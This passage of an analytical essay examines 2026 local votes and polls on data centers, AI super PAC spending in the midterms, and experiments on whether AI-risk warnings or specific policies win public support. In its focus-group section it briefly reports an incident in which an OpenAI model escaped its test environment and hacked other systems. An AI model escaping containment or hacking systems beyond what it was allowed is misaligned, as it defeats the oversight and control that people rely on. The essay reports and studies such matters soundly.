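| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a permitted use or terms for a particular project | 6 |
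| Rejected a new review requirement for developments | 1 |

Only 20 of the 40 ballot results on data centers were bans or moratoriums, and nine were advisory votes that officials can ignore. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstates the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities in every case but one.

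In one of the larger fights, voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers. Stanciuc reports that Meta plans a $1 billion data center in this city of 20,000 people, drawing up to 1.4 gigawatts, more electricity than a million average American homes use. Trapnell counts the ban among five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta finds only three full bans, probably because Ballotpedia classifies bans with narrow exceptions as partial. Four other Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, notes that many measures use this threshold, which is meant to cover the largest companies' sites and exempt smaller ones.

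Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four separate measures to rezone residential land for industry, which would have let developers build data centers there. The same people decided all four on the same day, so the 41 measures are not 41 independent tests of opinion. A milder measure in Grove City, also in Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

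The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers, even though it was among the mildest limits on any ballot. Voters may have rejected it because it also covered other industrial projects, but Grove City's rule also covers other developments, and it passed. One small town's vote is too little evidence to support a general explanation.

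The measures also provide a check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In 28 of them a yes vote limited data centers, and in 13 a yes vote allowed or supported them. Voters passed 27 of the 28 and none of the 13, so they were clearly voting on what the measures would do. We can't assume that people answering an agree-disagree question in an online poll are paying the same attention to its content.

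### Comparing the votes with the polls

Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data center development. This appears to be a combined total, in which larger places count for more, so individual towns may have been much closer or more lopsided. To compare it with the polls, one has to leave out people who were neutral or unsure, because a ballot doesn't offer that answer:

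Quinnipiac: 65 ÷ (65 + 24) = 73% opposed

Emerson: 63 ÷ (63 + 27) = 70% opposed

Opposition to data centers was four to seven points higher in the vote than in these polls, and almost equal to the 76% in the NBC exit poll. That is a close match, considering that the polls were national and about a hypothetical data center, while the votes were local and often about a real one. It gives some reason to believe that people who tell a pollster they don't want a data center nearby mean it.

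The close match doesn't make the 41 places typical of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody organized a campaign for it. Montminy reports that in Ballotpedia's September count, residents' petitions had produced 31 of 38 measures, and local governing bodies had referred the other seven. A town that would welcome a data center's tax revenue has no reason to collect signatures against one, and nearly all of the roughly 35,000 municipal and township governments in the United States have held no such vote. The 40-to-1 record is therefore good evidence about places with organized opposition but much weaker evidence about the rest.

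No state held a statewide vote on limiting data centers. Opponents in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by July. Gathering that many signatures takes money and organization, so the failure doesn't mean that Ohioans would have voted the amendment down. Its backers are now aiming for November 2027. A statewide vote would test public opinion far better than local votes do, because it would include towns without a data center fight.

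Two facts make the selection problem less serious. Harwood's measure, the one exception, was a citizens' initiative, so every measure that local officials put on the ballot went against data centers. Officials may also refer questions only when residents are already angry, but they don't need a petition to do it. Polls, which draw people from everywhere, also found large majorities against data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed a local data center, both nationally and in every state with a closely fought Senate race. Selection probably explains why the result was 40 to 1 and not, say, 33 to 8, but it's unlikely to have reversed the overall direction.

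Voters also decided six local measures earlier in 2026, all against data centers. Three more votes are due in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

### Power bills and rules for AI models

These votes are weak evidence of support for AI regulation, mainly because a person can want cheaper electricity and have no view on whether the government should test AI models. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, who said that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Someone with that complaint might be satisfied if the data center's developer paid for its own power plant.

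The ABC poll shows that some people who like AI oppose new data centers. Half of adults said AI was good for them personally, and about two-thirds opposed new data centers, so at least one in six must hold both views. Similarly, close to one in ten must think AI is good for society and oppose new data centers.

The local measures also don't affect what a developer does with a model. A company shut out of Piqua can train the same system somewhere else, whether or not it tests the system for safety. Enough local refusals could slow AI development as a whole, and Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But that slowdown would be a side effect of people's decisions about land, water and power.

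AI may still have influenced the vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports on a discussion among election experts a week later. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, had heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. When told that data centers also support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine. Focus groups can't show how common such feelings are. A pollster could measure this by adding "I don't trust AI" to the list of reasons, or by asking a random half of a sample about an AI data center and the other half about an ordinary one.

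### The nuclear freeze of 1982

Americans have voted before on a simple demand to halt a dangerous technology. The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. In the fall of 1982, ten states held referendums on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of voters on these measures were in favor, although in California, where the Reagan administration's opposition was prominent, the vote was only 52% to 48%.

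National polls from the period usually put support at around 70%. In May 1982, a *New York Times*/CBS News poll found 72% in favor. When the pollsters specified that the Soviet Union would end up with somewhat greater nuclear strength, support fell to about 30%, and most people also opposed a freeze if either side could cheat without being caught. People could hold both views, because the original proposal promised that neither thing would happen. But opponents of the freeze argued that both would, so the dispute was about conditions that the short version of the question left out. The House of Representatives passed a softened freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

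A pause on AI development or a national data center moratorium faces this difficulty because a rival country might carry on, whereas a town can refuse a data center without anyone else's cooperation. The export restrictions in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill are one attempt to address the problem. No poll on an AI pause has yet asked whether people would support one if China would pull ahead or could cheat undetected. The experience of the freeze suggests that such a question could reduce support for a pause far more than the general objections about innovation did in the 2023 polls, and that winning dozens of local votes on data centers would not prevent this.

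### How much AI mattered to voters in the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on the same day, and some commentators gave AI part of the credit. Polls seem to contradict each other on how much AI matters to people compared with other issues.

Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) gives results for 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC News poll and the exit poll. Mills reports a discussion in which Buchanan described Cygnal's result.

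| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | The most important issue for Congress | 1% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of the options |
| NBC News exit poll, November | How much of a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 56% called them crucial or a major factor |

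The first three questions made each issue compete with all the others, while the exit poll let people call any number of things a major factor. In the first format, someone who cares a good deal about data centers and slightly more about grocery prices counts only toward prices. In the second, that person can name both. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, which is the kind of number a rating question produces for a dominant issue. When people had to choose, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving roughly 30% for all other issues combined.

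Reason's subheading, which says that a majority of voters considered data centers "a top issue", overstates the exit poll's finding. CBS News more carefully describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so CBS may be reporting the same finding rather than a second one.

Reason has a better argument about the single-choice polls. Many people worry about data centers because they expect higher electricity prices, and if asked to pick one issue from a list, they would probably choose the cost of living. The low figures therefore understate how much data centers mattered as part of that broader concern. This argument doesn't help advocates of rules on AI models, because their concerns aren't connected to household bills in the same way.

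Neither format can show whether AI changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and concluded that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Democrats opposed local data centers, compared with 56% of Republicans, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had switched parties. Republicans who opposed them mainly voted for Republicans anyway. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) reports that opponents of data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who had called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". But Brown also led among people who rated the economy badly, so data centers may not be why their opponents voted for him.

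Campaigns for governor give mixed evidence on whether opposing data centers helps candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all after long periods of Republican control. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centers until the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had told regulators in September to halt data center permits. When both candidates support limits, voters have less reason to choose between them on that issue. Reason offers this as an explanation for why Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Another explanation is that campaigns in difficult races were quicker to try the subject.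 Because the advertisements weren't randomly assigned, the comparison can't show whether they hurt the candidates who ran them.

### Trust in the parties

An issue can move votes between parties only if people also think one party would handle it better, and most didn't think so about AI. Mollenkamp cites an NBC News poll from late February and early March in which 33% of registered voters thought neither party would be good at handling AI, 20% favored Republicans and 19% Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune describes, few people gave either party an advantage by the fall, though 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

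A poll taken after the election gave Democrats a much clearer lead on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Hart Research found them 21 points ahead among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in telling Democrats that the issue helps them, sponsored the poll. The result is still plausible, since Trump was promoting data centers while many Democrats campaigned against them. But voters may trust a party to keep data centers out of their town without trusting it to regulate AI.

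### Races with heavy AI spending

AI companies and investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing from investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman in August 2025. It supported candidates of both parties. Its main rival, Public First, favors regulation and is unrelated to the polling firm cited earlier.

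Most of the direct spending came early. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York race that Alex Bores lost. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. The group may have been saving money, or it may have decided that open support from the AI industry had begun to hurt candidates.

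AI super PACs made their biggest general election bet on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Newsweek puts the AI money behind her at $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline" and won. The advertisements also linked data centers to living costs and to Graham's loyalty to Trump, so it is hard to say which part of the message worked, if any did. Most of the other Republicans AI committees supported also lost, and Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

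White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. The side they supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. They won everywhere else, but White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their candidates were always going to win those races. The losses show that the money couldn't save candidates in a bad year for Republicans, but not that voters punished anyone for taking it.

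Newsweek tried to address that question more directly by scoring every member of Congress on AI policy. It classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication as "boosters", and concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. Supporting that conclusion requires comparing them with the Republicans who won. If most of the winners were boosters too, 13 out of 15 would be unremarkable, and Republicans in Congress did lean toward the booster side on data centers.

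In Piqua, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's data center, according to Stanciuc. A recall over a single project leaves little doubt about what angered voters, unlike a vote for Congress.

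## Fear of AI compared with support for specific rules

A voter can oppose a data center without having a view on whether AI is dangerous, but campaigners for rules on AI models have to decide how much to talk about the danger. Some believe that specific proposals win more support than warnings. The poll results are mixed, and hardly anyone has run an experiment that would test this belief properly.

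### One poll with both kinds of question

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same adults about the danger and about rules.

| Question | Stronger answer | Milder answer | Total | Opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned, 38% | Somewhat concerned, 35% | 73% | 25% |
| Importance of guardrails for AI | Very important, 74% | Somewhat important, 17% | 91% | 7% |
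| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | Not reported | Not reported | 86% | 9% |

Support for the standards was 13 points higher than concern about survival, even though the question mentioned a cost. But people could both worry and want rules, and at least 59% of adults must have done so. The answer scales also differ, so the gap depends on which answers one counts. Support for guardrails exceeds concern by 18 points if one includes the milder answers and by 36 if one counts only the "very" answers.

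It is more useful to work out how many people want rules without fearing for human survival. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, another 13% of adults must have supported them too. Only 27% were unconcerned or gave no opinion, so the share of that group in favor was at least

(86% − 73%) ÷ 27% = 48%

About half of the people who don't worry about survival, and possibly many more, would therefore accept standards that slow AI down. Other concerns could explain their support. In the same poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

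Many people who are concerned about AI don't support the strictest policies, either. Only 30% of these adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, so at least 43% were concerned about survival but did not choose that option.

The two policy questions provide no evidence that specific proposals are more popular. "Guardrails", which could mean almost anything, polled five points higher than independent standards. This is only weak evidence that specificity lowers support, because one question was about importance, while the other was about support and mentioned slower development.

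People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%), so a campaign that warns only about AI escaping human control leaves out the more common worry. A rule requiring safety tests can cover both dangers, and people can support it without agreeing on which is worse.

### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two surveys that used the same sentence. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 70%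 agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the groups differ in so many ways that its cause is unclear. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may contribute, since it tends to be weaker among educated people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a lower national figure from another poll, with 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing. The main reason people gave for disagreeing was that other priorities mattered more. As Rethink points out, these people might still support action to reduce the risk. Some may have objected mainly to the comparison with nuclear war.

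Although the statement proposes no policy, it polled better than some specific proposals did in 2023. Support was 49% for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and between 51% and 69% for a six-month pause. Whether a specific proposal gets more support than an abstract warning seems to depend mostly on how demanding the proposal is.

The comparison also depends on which question about AI risk is used. In 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 27% of voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought extinction was likely. Someone could conclude that fear is more widespread than support for a policy backed by 60% if they used the first figure, but much less widespread if they used the second.

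Kestin and Soares also tested whether an event could change people's minds. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, gave a short talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to 70%. Agreement with the statement rose from 93% to 96%.

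This audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker and moderator ran the study themselves. Newcomers' estimates changed the most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. The survey included no question on policy, so it can't show whether people who became more afraid also became more supportive of rules.

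### Choosing between policies with different features

In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, each of the 14,239 participants in seven countries compared nine pairs of policy packages, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The packages varied in their goal (strengthening either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. Before each set of three pairs, participants read about benefits and risks at similar length.

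Packages aimed at safety won 56% of the time and packages aimed at innovation 44%, which is the 12-point gap that Lundgren and Tallberg report. These averages understate the preference somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both packages had the same goal. In those pairs the goal couldn't affect the choice, and each package won half the time on average. If *p* is the share choosing safety when the goals differed, then

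0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%

and *p* is about 60%. By the same calculation, a government proposal beat one from technology firms about 53% of the time, and an international proposal beat a national one by a similar margin.

Sixty percent is a much smaller majority than the 80% who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's American poll. The alternatives offered probably explain part of the difference, since Gallup's fast option meant fewer rules, while this experiment's alternative was stronger innovation, which sounds good. Some of the other countries also lowered the average. The preference for safety was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Careless answering doesn't explain the difference, because leaving out the participants who failed a demanding attention check, about four in ten, barely changed the results.

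The United States, with 2,012 participants, was among the three countries with the strongest preference for safety. Americans also preferred government to technology firms but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The latter result matches the near-even split on international coordination in Fox News' May 2026 poll.

Bills are full of details about who regulates and at what level, but changing these details moved choices by only about three points. The broad purpose of the rules mattered four times as much. A campaigner might conclude that it's better to explain what a bill is for than how its agency would work.

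However, a small average can result from strong preferences that cancel out. Having government in charge mattered about nine points more to participants with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than to people with none of these, and safety mattered about nine points less. Participants had no clear preference between government and firms for AI at work, but they preferred government for policing and warfare.

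A more basic problem with using the experiment to test specific proposals is that all the packages were about equally vague. None included a safety test, a license or a fine. Lundgren and Tallberg compared different goals and institutions, not vague and precise versions of the same policy.

### Experiments with warnings

A randomized experiment can show whether a warning raises support for rules, but most tests of messages about AI have measured other outcomes, such as concern or willingness to act.

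Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, to read about its energy use and emissions, or to read nothing. The text about energy use and emissions lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of about 42 in the group that read nothing.

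The effect on policy support was thus less than a fifth of the effect on beliefs, although support had plenty of room to rise. The policy effect is also less certain. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a *p*-value of 0.027. A standard two-sided test would roughly double that figure, putting it just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

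There is less evidence on job loss. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If the effect is limited to those people, messages about job loss may raise public support less than one would expect from the number of people worried about jobs.

For catastrophic risk, the closest thing to a policy result comes from a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*. After three minutes of material about it, 79% of participants reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal rules. But people aren't reliable judges of how much a message has changed their minds, and someone who already favored federal rules could easily say the material made them more supportive. A randomized comparison avoids this problem because participants don't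 have to describe their own change.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested catastrophic warnings in three larger online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. According to the summary of their findings in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This weakens the objection that such warnings distract the public from problems like bias and job loss. But the experiments measured concern, so they leave open whether the warnings increase support for any law.

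The way a warning is presented also affects how people respond to it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Stories about individual victims raised concern more than stories built on statistics. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, many participants lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster after reading an argument for it, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts suspects that the counterarguments printed underneath caused this, because estimates rose overall once it removed them. A warning that works well when tested alone may therefore do much worse in a real campaign, where people also hear counterarguments.

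### Concrete harms and concrete policies

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the most cited American test of messages, compared different kinds of warning about AI. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 adults sets of four messages drawn at random from 18, three on each of six themes, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

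"Concrete" in the title refers to harms. Losing one's job, for example, is a more concrete danger than extinction. Campaigners who prefer specific proposals sometimes cite this kind of result, but the test only suggests which warning to use and can't show whether a policy would do better than all of them.

The method also ranks messages only against one another, so it doesn't show how much any of them increases support for rules. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the results as showing what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose the most compelling message, which doesn't mean they would act on it. In the study's own focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

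Campaigners have a reason to study whether people act, since most people already say they want rules but few treat AI as a priority. In a poll for Alex Bores's organization, reported by Gold, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI ranked last among 13 issues. A message could help a campaign by making people care more, even if it wins no new supporters.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a British trial that measured willingness to act more directly. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read different warnings about AI. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break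 down the signatures by message, so it's unclear which warning led people to sign.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that the message had no effect. The post is also a second-hand account with at least one doubtful figure. It cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and Scala, who work there, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Still, jobs ranked above extinction in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. The results may differ on whether jobs make the best message overall, but the American test included no environmental messages for comparison.

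The most direct evidence that specific policies do better than vague ones comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds held in July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script proposed six measures:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
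- reports of worrying incidents by AI companies;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, as the Quinnipiac figures would suggest. In both rounds, conservatives were more open to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, which is a plausible explanation for the claim. A general call for regulation may make them picture the kind of government they dislike, while a kill switch sounds limited and practical. But focus groups are small, participants influence one another, and these participants heard a case for safety rules before discussing them. They also weren't randomly assigned to hear either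 the vague proposal or the specific ones.

Specific examples also made the warnings more persuasive. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the incident made catastrophe plausible, but it also changed other parts of the script and tested the two versions on different dates, so the effect could be smaller than it looked.

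### Beliefs behind support for slowdowns and bans

Surveys show that people who fear AI are more likely to want strict policies. Bullock and colleagues analyzed the 2023 AIMS survey and found that perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning advanced AI. Their figures below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. For example, someone whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average supported a slowdown about half a standard deviation more than an otherwise similar person with average perceived risk.

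| Belief | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear relationship |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

"Perceived risk" here is broader than fear of extinction. It averages agreement with four statements, which cover harm to oneself, harm to people in the United States, harm to future generations, and extinction. Extinction drew the least agreement. Someone who worries that AI will hurt their grandchildren's job prospects would count as seeing a high risk.

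Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, probably also inflates these relationships. People with this tendency will agree both that AI is dangerous and that governments should ban it. The measure of support for a slowdown included one reversed statement, which partly offsets the tendency, but the measure of support for bans included none. Perceived risk was more closely related to support for bans than to support for a slowdown, as one would expect from acquiescence, though it may also be that only the most worried people want to go as far as a ban. Even a genuine relationship wouldn't show that making people more afraid would increase their support.

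Other studies also found that perceived risk matters more than ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left and right barely differed. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a European study, found that one of the best predictors of support for legal requirements was whether people thought the EU's existing rules went far enough. This finding explains little, because thinking the rules are too weak is nearly the same as wanting stronger ones.

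Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters to rate 18 risks from AI. The voters considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. That fits with people wanting precautions against a disaster they don't expect.

Fear may therefore matter more for some policies than for others, though no experiment has tested this. Because 86% of adults already support safety standards, a frightening message can persuade few others. Bans on advanced AI divide the public more, so a shift in perceived risk might change many people's minds. If so, warnings would help a campaign for a ban on superintelligence much more than one for safety tests.

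### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomize both the text participants read and the specificity of the policy they rate. Each participant would first read one of five texts of equal length, about extinction, misuse, job loss, harm to children or something unrelated to AI. Each would then rate, on the same answer scale, one of three versions of the same policy: a general call for stricter regulation, a simple demand such as safety tests before release, or a precise rule with a named agency and a penalty. Comparing the texts would show whether warnings raise support, and comparing the versions would show whether specificity does. The combinations would show whether a warning raises support for some versions more than others.

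Such a test needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups when about a share *p* supports the policy, researchers need roughly

people per group = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

With 70% support, detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,300 people per text, or around 6,600 in all. The three versions of the policy could share the same participants. Testing whether a warning's effect differs by five points between versions would take about 2,600 people in each of the 15 combinations of text and version, or nearly 40,000 in total. Detecting a ten-point difference in the effect would take only about 10,000, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg recruited.

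No published study appears to have randomized both the message people saw and how precisely the policy was described. Brodeur and colleagues randomized the message but asked about only one kind of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the policy but not the precision of its description. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found majority support for oversight across eight questions, but the same people answered all of them, and the questions differed in policy as well as wording.

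According to the LessWrong post, no experiment with a representative US sample has tested which messages move people to act. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, describes American and British studies with eight conditions each and about 1,600 participants. Even with 1,600 in each country, each condition would have only about 200 people, enough to detect differences of about 13 points or more in support for a policy. Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that a single message's effect is probably smaller than that.
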